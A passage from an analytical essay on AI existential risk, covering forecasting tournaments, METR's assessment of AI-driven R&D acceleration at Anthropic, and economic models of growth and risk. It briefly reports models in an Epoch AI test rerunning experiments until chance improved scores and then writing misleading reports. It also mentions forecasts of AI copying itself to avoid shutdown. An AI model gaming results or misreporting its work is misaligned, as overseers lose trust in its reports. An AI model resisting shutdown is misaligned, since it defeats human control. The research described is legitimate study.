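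Flint says that existential risk is higher today than it was a few millennia ago. He deliberately leaves out the risk from AI and relies on the other dangers, because an argument that AI is dangerous would be circular if it assumed that AI is dangerous.

A reader objected that this reasoning is still circular. Until about 1945, nobody thought that technological progress could end human history, and the reader thinks people were right not to. Michael Faraday's discoveries about electricity in the nineteenth century greatly increased human power without putting anyone's survival at risk at the time. One can call them dangerous only because they eventually led to computers and so to AI. But that persuades only people who already believe that AI is dangerous, which is what Flint is trying to show.

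Flint replied that existential risk comes from a badly coordinated humanity having dangerous technology. If bioweapons raise the risk, he argued, then so did the discoveries that made them possible, and the earlier discoveries that led to those. He also pointed out that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, so any claim about existential risk, past or present, has to be about what might have happened.

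The reader and Flint were measuring different quantities. The reader meant the hazard rate, which stays flat and very low for nearly all of the ten thousand years and then rises once, around 1945. Flint was measuring how much each discovery added to the dangers of later centuries. His curve climbs much earlier, but its height at every date depends on how dangerous one thinks later inventions will be.

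Leaving out AI is not enough to avoid circular reasoning, because engineered pandemics that could end humanity and unforeseen dangers also belong to the future. In Ord's figures, dropping AI alone leaves an existential risk of 8.7% over the next hundred years. Dropping everything that people have not yet invented leaves 0.3%, which is still 30 times the natural risk. The reader would presumably accept a rise of this kind. Such a rise supports a weaker version of Flint's claim, that a large gain in power has raised existential risk at least once and might do so again.

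Flint also argued that nobody was choosing the pace of AI with safety in mind, because companies were releasing systems as fast as ordinary commercial incentives led them to. That was a fair description of 2021, but by 2026 there were exceptions. The AI company Anthropic voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos, and in June the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two later Anthropic models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* recounts. These departures from the commercial pace are small, but they show that companies and governments have some control over it.

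### Low numbers from the same history

Other people look at the same history and conclude that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the tournament as a contest between the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' track record on short-run questions.

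Superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of specialists, debated again and submitted new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

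| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

For extinction caused by AI, the "specialists" in the table are those who work on AI. Individual answers varied enormously around the medians. If we leave out the few participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% put the chance of AI causing extinction anywhere from about one in a million to 37%.

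Part of the gap between superforecasters and specialists came from disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that it would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. It was still about half the specialists' figure, which did not rely on that assumption.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One critic suspected that the specialists had anchored on earlier forecasts. The background material on AI listed seven, four of them exactly 5%. But the superforecasters had access to the same list and ended up far below those forecasts,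 so anchoring can explain the gap between the groups only if the superforecasters were much better at resisting it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a different survey, finds that many AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey can't separate these explanations, so we can't use it to decide whose estimate to prefer.

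### Why they disagree

To find out what caused the gap, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who thought existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were very concerned about it. It found many of the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the medians don't measure how common each view is. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

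During the collaboration, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, follow-up questions indicated that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

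Both groups also thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected very capable AI to exist for a long time without taking over, and many also thought that killing every living human would remain difficult.

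The sceptics and the concerned group chose different reference classes for AI, and that choice determines much of a forecaster's answer. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity improbable. The concerned group started from the observation that large mammals often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents.

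The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics therefore also saw substantial danger from AI, but they spread it over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. If the hazard rate were constant, a 30% risk over a thousand years would mean about 3.5% per century. But the sceptics put existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.12%, so much of their 30% must be for later centuries or for outcomes other than extinction or collapse.

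Few events before 2030 seemed likely to settle the disagreement. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or a little over one percentage point. The sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would sway them much more than theoretical arguments.

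### How good were the forecasts?

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so soon, and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

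The results don't show that the specialists are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen, the specialists more so. People who did well on the short-run questions did not tend toward any particular view about long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The underestimate of AI progress does remove one reason for low risk estimates, the belief that AI would advance slowly, but it isn't evidence against the belief that very capable AI would not kill everyone.

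Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This counts in favour of extrapolation in general. But Forecasting Research Institute researchers explain that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or rare events that did not happen. Nobody has measured existential risk over time, so there is no trend to extend. A rule that predicts no change would forecast no existential catastrophe every year, and would be right every year until one happened.

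AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws the stronger conclusion stated in its title. The essay grants that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late, but argues that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion either. The tournament gives good support to the view that nobody should treat a particular figure as reliable. It gives less support to ignoring the risk, because disagreement among informed people about whether a risk is 0.1% or 20% doesn't show that it is close to zero. AI also differs from an alien invasion in that people are building it.

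### The forecasts of 2026

The figures from 2022 and 2023 predate most of the recent advances in AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, which had more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public at its launch in 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

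The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Ord's similar figure for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which such a disaster need not be. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median for extinction was about a third of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio held here, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply roughly a 3% chance of extinction. Ord's figure also covers a permanent dictatorship, which the last row's wording leaves out because a dictatorship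 need not kill anyone.

Most experts don't expect the rapid world either. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming this happens at all this century. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in seven chance and treated all other cases as the slow world would get an overall risk of about 3% by 2100. Including worlds in between would raise this somewhat.

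The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Superforecasters expect serious accidents, as people have seen with earlier technologies, but are far more doubtful about events that have never happened.

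Forecasts for extinction itself are harder to find. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points from AI. The paper compares this with Ord's one in six as though both were estimates of extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate covers the hundred years from 2020 and includes collapses and dystopias that leave people alive, so part of the difference comes from how the two define the risk. Definitions also differ between Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation a one in two chance of getting through the century. Lofthouse asked Ord why his odds were so much better than Rees's, and Ord answered that Rees had included collapses from which people would recover.

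In June and July 2026 the panel considered the benefits of AI in the same two worlds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that with rapid progress Americans would live to 95 on average by 2100 instead of 85, and rich countries would grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate. An economy growing by 5% a year doubles every 14 years, whereas an extrapolation at constant risk per step needed a doubling every 15 months to reach a risk of one in six. The experts who give a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe in this world therefore evidently did not reach that figure by extending the curve of economic growth. They must think that a step in AI is more dangerous than a typical step of twentieth-century invention, or that taking the same steps faster makes each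 of them more dangerous. Both optimists and pessimists gave the second reason in their written explanations, saying that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

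## Would compressing a century of progress into a decade raise the risk?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the worry that rapid progress leaves people too little time to adapt. They imagine that all the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925.

### 1925 to 2025 in ten years

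In this history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project starts that October, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Close calls with nuclear war happen more than once a year on average. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

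MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger in compressing a century of progress into a decade comes from whatever fails to speed up, above all human decisions. If every process ran ten times as fast, including thought and conversation, the same events would happen in the same order. But people would still need time to read, argue and learn from mistakes, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. Speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing people down, so they also imagine technology advancing as it really did over the century while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

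As evidence that time matters, they quote Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement about something that did not happen, but he was well placed to make it.

The 31-hour crisis is a less convincing example than it looks, because the figure comes from dividing everything by ten, including the time leaders spent thinking and diplomats spent carrying messages. If people also thought ten times as fast, 31 hours would feel like 13 days. If they kept their normal pace, many crises would still last for days, and deadlines would shrink only where technology set them, such as the time an enemy needs to ready its missiles. The more general problem would be overlap, since more than four months' worth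 of new technology would arrive while a government spent 13 days on one crisis.

The paper claims that fast progress would bring distinctive problems for which people should prepare, but not that it would be worse overall than slow progress. MacAskill went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that he expects progress to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He thought economic growth of about 10% a year, similar to China's at its fastest, would be a good pace. He also thought the speed-up could go well beyond a century in a decade. To illustrate a thousand years in a decade, he described a medieval king who has to replace bows and arrows with atomic weapons while coming to terms with being descended from monkeys.

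### Why it might happen, and what could stop it

The long-run growth record gives no clear reason to expect a tenfold speed-up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for one from trends in AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold. Each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and each unit can run about ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability.

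MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on yearly growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. AI effort doubles roughly every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often. Even at that smaller ratio, AI could go from doing very little of the research to doing most of it very quickly. If AI supplied a thousandth as much research as people do, at these rates it would catch up in a little over two years, and a year later it would supply 24 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

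Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries become harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train models has stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own development. Research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

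In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, but several of his objections also bear on the compressed century. One is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept improving chips at the same pace only by spending vastly more on research. The 600-fold requirement already allows for a decline of this kind, though nobody knows how steep it will be.

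Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become only ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let f be the share of the work that AI can speed up, measured by how long it takes now, and let k be how many times faster that share becomes:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

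Compressing a century of progress into a decade requires that the steps AI can't speed up, such as trials and construction, take no more than a tenth of the time that research takes now, however much AI effort is available. Suppose AI does the other steps a thousand times faster. If those steps now take half the time, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If they take 90% of the time, research goes 9.9 times as fast, and if they take 99%, about 91 times.

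MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest field does not set the average pace, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. They add that almost unlimited thinking time would allow much better experiments, which robots could later carry out. But a century of progress concentrated in those fields would differ from the twentieth century, when the atomic bomb, the jet aircraft and the contraceptive pill all depended on physical experiments and factories. A century's worth of new mathematics in ten years would probably strain governments much less than all of those inventions would in the same period.

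Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and weather forecasts. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. But steady gains can still take a system past an important threshold, such as being able to prove a theorem that people could not.

### What AI had sped up by late 2026

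AI passed that point in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, such results show how fast AI can advance a field when experiments don't slow it down. They are weak evidence about fields where progress has to wait for experiments.

Research on AI itself is a harder test, because researchers have to try out their ideas on expensive computers. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,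 in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

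A doubling is far from a tenfold speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If both figures are roughly right, the company's gain was much smaller than its employees' individual gains. The bottleneck formula gives this result if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast. The comparison is crude, because people judge their own productivity badly and the 12-fold figure describes a newer model than those behind most of the year's progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

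The doubling may also apply only to work that is easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR cautions it might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gives some support to that caution. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, and the other achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still could not fully match it.

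These findings are compatible with METR's, because AI can double a company's pace by helping its researchers while still failing to do research alone. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude takes part in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development work but leads only 26% of it. The AI company OpenAI found similar unevenness among its own agents. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

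Whether the speed-up will feed on itself is a separate question. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that sustained acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the performance of the software, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at about 50%. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR reported one less than six weeks later. METR's report counts against his reading of the trend, but his calculation could still be right, because AI could double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining loop. Progress has also jumped before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies introduced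 models trained to reason through a problem before answering.

Better methods now contribute a great deal to progress in AI, which makes it less dependent on building larger computers. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed a factor of three. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a factor of 16 to 60 for models matching abilities that others have already reached.

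All of this evidence comes from mathematics and computing, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the fastest progress. It shows that progress has accelerated in those fields, but does not yet show the same for technology as a whole. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill named areas that would lag. New drugs would still need human trials, and an ideal study of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous because some harmful technologies, such as software for cyberattacks, can be developed without a laboratory.

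### How total risk depends on speed

Faster progress may bring more danger per year, but a given amount of progress then takes fewer years. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the hazard rate rises with speed. Let v be the speed of progress compared with normal, and suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to v^p. A stretch of progress that would normally take T years now takes T/v years, so:

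cumulative risk = (normal hazard rate × v^p) × (T/v) = normal cumulative risk × v^(p−1)

A tenfold speed-up therefore multiplies the cumulative risk by 10^(p−1). Start from a 1% probability of existential catastrophe over a century of progress at normal speed, which is Ord's guess for the twentieth century:

| p | Cumulative risk multiplied by | Probability of catastrophe over the same progress |
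|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 100 | 63% |

A p of 0 describes a constant state risk, so people who pass through the dangerous period in a tenth of the time face a tenth of the risk. A p of 1 describes transition risk in Jones's roulette model, where speed doesn't change the total risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse's uniform acceleration also has a p of 1, since the same crises happen with the same results. A p above 1 corresponds to von Neumann's worry about pace. If the compressed century had as many close calls as the real one, a p of 2 would mean that each was about ten times as likely to end in catastrophe.

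For compression alone to raise the risk from 1% to Ord's one in six, p would have to be about 2.3. The calculation also leaves out any risk after the century's worth of progress is complete. If people reached the technology of 2125 by 2035, their safety afterwards would depend on how the hazard rate changes at higher levels of technology, which models like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's address.

If p is above 1, progress that comes in bursts is riskier than the same progress spread evenly over the same period. Suppose that p is 2, and that half of the century's progress takes the usual 50 years while the other half takes five. The probability of catastrophe is then 5.4%, compared with 1.8% if the progress were spread evenly over the 55 years. This helps explain MacAskill and Moorhouse's unusual suggestion to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer and peaks at a lower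 speed. Starting earlier would help only if the early progress replaced some of what would otherwise have happened during the fastest period.

### What bears on p

Any estimate of p has to come from evidence about how well people cope when they have less time. Fitting a curve to twentieth-century data won't work, because growth varied too little between the century's main periods and no existential catastrophe occurred at any growth rate.

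Slow adaptation alone does not push p above 1. Armies needed about 20 years to learn to use a new weapon. Suppose that one dangerous invention arrives each year for a century, and that each likewise carries a fixed annual risk for the 20 years people need to learn to handle it. If all hundred arrived within a decade instead, each would still be dangerous for 20 years, so the total risk would be the same and p would be 1.

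The result changes if inventions are dangerous in combination, as a new missile might be when the other side relies on an untested warning system. Compressing the century makes many more inventions unfamiliar at once. The total time that inventions spend unfamiliar together, summed over every pair, becomes 4.7 times as large, which corresponds to a p of about 1.7. If officials also had too little attention for so many problems, each one would take longer to solve and p would be higher still.

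Robert Kennedy's remark suggests that p is above 1 for crises, because it implies that leaders with less time would have made a more dangerous choice. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how oversight can fall behind. In August the company published a report on the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training newer models. At a doubled pace, that delay is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

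Some kinds of oversight do speed up with the technology. Infobae reports that Anthropic's automated monitors examined more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and blocked about one in every 47,000, a volume that no human staff could have checked. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that AI advisers could help leaders significantly. But governments make many of the decisions that matter most in a crisis, and MacAskill expects them to adopt AI advisers more slowly than companies because of privacy and procurement rules.

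In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert thought a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes, so we can't attribute the difference to speed. For dangers that people create, a p somewhat above 1 seems more likely than one below it, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it is closer to 1.2 or 2. Starting from the same 1%, a p of 1.2 gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, and a p of 2 gives 9.6%.

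## Could further growth bring the risk down?

A compressed century would bring forward whatever level of danger follows it. If that level is lower than today's, faster progress could make humanity safer in the long run, even if the transition were dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner first made this case in a 2019 draft paper, and in *The Risks of Stagnation* he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He and Philip Trammell have since replaced the original model. The mathematics below follows their December 2024 version, and a December 2025 revision states the conclusion more cautiously.

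### Passing through danger faster

Suppose at first that all risk is state risk, so that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The faster technology advances, the less time the world spends at each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of technological change at A) dA

In a simple example, technology passes through three stages with hazard rates of 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.05% a year, followed by perfect safety. At normal speed each stage lasts 50 years. Doubling the speed throughout cuts each stage to 25 years, which halves the total hazard.

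| Probability of catastrophe | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 50 years | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Over the whole passage | 13.9% | 7.2% |

Acceleration would more than double the risk during the first 50 years, although it would halve the risk of the whole passage. A reader of the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed this pattern in Aschenbrenner's first draft. The draft's graphs covered centuries, but faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years, and people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years. Ord's one-in-six estimate also covers a hundred years, so faster growth could raise it while improving humanity's chances of lasting survival.

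A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that speeding up stops making sense if the peak of the curve is high enough. In this model, a higher peak makes speed more valuable. If the middle stage carried a 2% annual risk, the chance of surviving all three stages would be 35% at normal speed and 59% at double speed. But this comparison assumes that people have to cross the peak. A world that stopped at the first stage would face a 0.05% annual risk forever. It would eventually be destroyed, but it would last 2,000 years on average, which someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries might prefer.

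If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and acceleration can make it come sooner but not make it more likely. In this first model, then, faster progress either improves the chance of lasting survival or makes no difference to it. But the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who speeds up progress on this basis alone does so in "blind hope".

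### Safety on a fixed timetable

The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves:

hazard rate = A(t) / (1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−1.5, and the area under that curve is 2. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−0.5, and the area up to time T is 2 × (√(1 + T) − 1), which grows without limit as T increases. The units of time are arbitrary.

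| | Slower technology, (1 + t)^0.5 | Faster technology, (1 + t)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate at t = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazard rate at t = 99 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Cumulative risk by t = 99 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Cumulative risk for ever | 2 | Infinite |
| Chance of lasting survival | 14% | 0% |

The hazard falls continually in both worlds, but in the faster one it falls too slowly to leave any chance of lasting survival. So evidence that the world is getting safer each year would not by itself show that it is on course to survive.

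Only some safety measures are likely to speed up along with research. Better vaccines should, because they come from the same research that makes dangerous biology easier. Treaties and trust between governments take time that research can't easily shorten, as do many of the human decisions that would lag in a compressed century. The more safety depends on these slower processes, the closer the world is to the counterexample.

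### How wealth could buy safety

Economists have a reason to think that safety will respond to growth. In many countries pollution rose during industrialisation and later fell, as richer people became willing to pay for clean air. The resulting hump-shaped graph is called an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an existential risk Kuznets curve with the same shape. Their second model has two equations:

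consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky products. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles when technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share. If they instead keep their old standard of living and put the whole gain into safety, x halves. This divides the hazard by four, which more than offsets the doubling from technology, so the hazard falls by half overall.

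An imaginary planner chooses x to balance present consumption against the value of the future. While people are poor, giving up consumption hurts them and the future is worth less, so the planner consumes everything and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds little to their lives, while a catastrophe would destroy much more. The planner then cuts x faster, and faster technological progress makes up for the cut, so consumption still grows.

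Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, and by about 65% if γ is 1.5. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of surviving for ever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any such chance, and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero. Many estimates of γ from economic behaviour are above 1. The result holds at any constant discount rate, so the planner need not care much about distant generations.

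Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve from 1949, with γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

The 65% is not a forecast, because the parameters were chosen partly to make the peak fall at about that date. Even if the simulation is taken at face value, risk falls slowly after the peak. In the long run the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after 2049. Growth must also continue forever and be fast enough. With these parameters, technology that grew only as the fourth power of time would not prevent eventual catastrophe.

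Some evidence supports the general mechanism. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. But spending aimed specifically at existential risk is still tiny. Ord put it at about $100 million a year in 2020, around a millionth of world output, though his estimate leaves out the cost of regulations and of precautions that people take mainly for other reasons.

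### When invention itself is the danger

Wealth has a less certain effect on transition risk. Without a policy response, acceleration raises this risk if p, the exponent that links danger to speed, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when a planner sets policy, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values in their simulation. The planner responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures, so acceleration need not raise the total risk even if danger rises steeply with speed.

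This higher threshold deserves little weight today. It applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices for safety, which doesn't happen until about 2049 in the simulation. Until then the threshold is 1, and the evidence on how people cope with haste suggests that p is somewhat higher. The result also depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Testing waste water for new diseases does this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect.

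When both kinds of risk are present, speed lowers one and may raise the other. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the December 2025 revision, the authors explain that this trade-off can make the safest growth rate finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A simple version shows how the balance works. For a fixed amount of progress at v times normal speed:

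cumulative risk = S/v + K × v^(p−1)

At normal speed, S is the state risk and K is the transition risk. If p is 2, the safest speed is √(S/K). The table shows different ways of dividing a cumulative risk of 1% between S and K.

| State risk, S | Transition risk, K | Safest speed | Risk at safest speed | Risk at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.2% | Twice normal | 0.8% | 2.1% |
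| 0.5% | 0.5% | Normal | 1% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | A third of normal | 0.6% | 9.0% |

In the abstract of the revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate there is no conflict between prosperity and survival. A positive rate rules out stagnation as the safest course, but it can still be well below the present rate. If the arrival of advanced AI is mostly a transition risk, the last row is the closest match, and in that case the safest course is to slow down.

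Commentators have drawn a stronger lesson. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, ends with the claim that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper doesn't support this, because its results concern the pace of technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also state that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

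### Betting on growth

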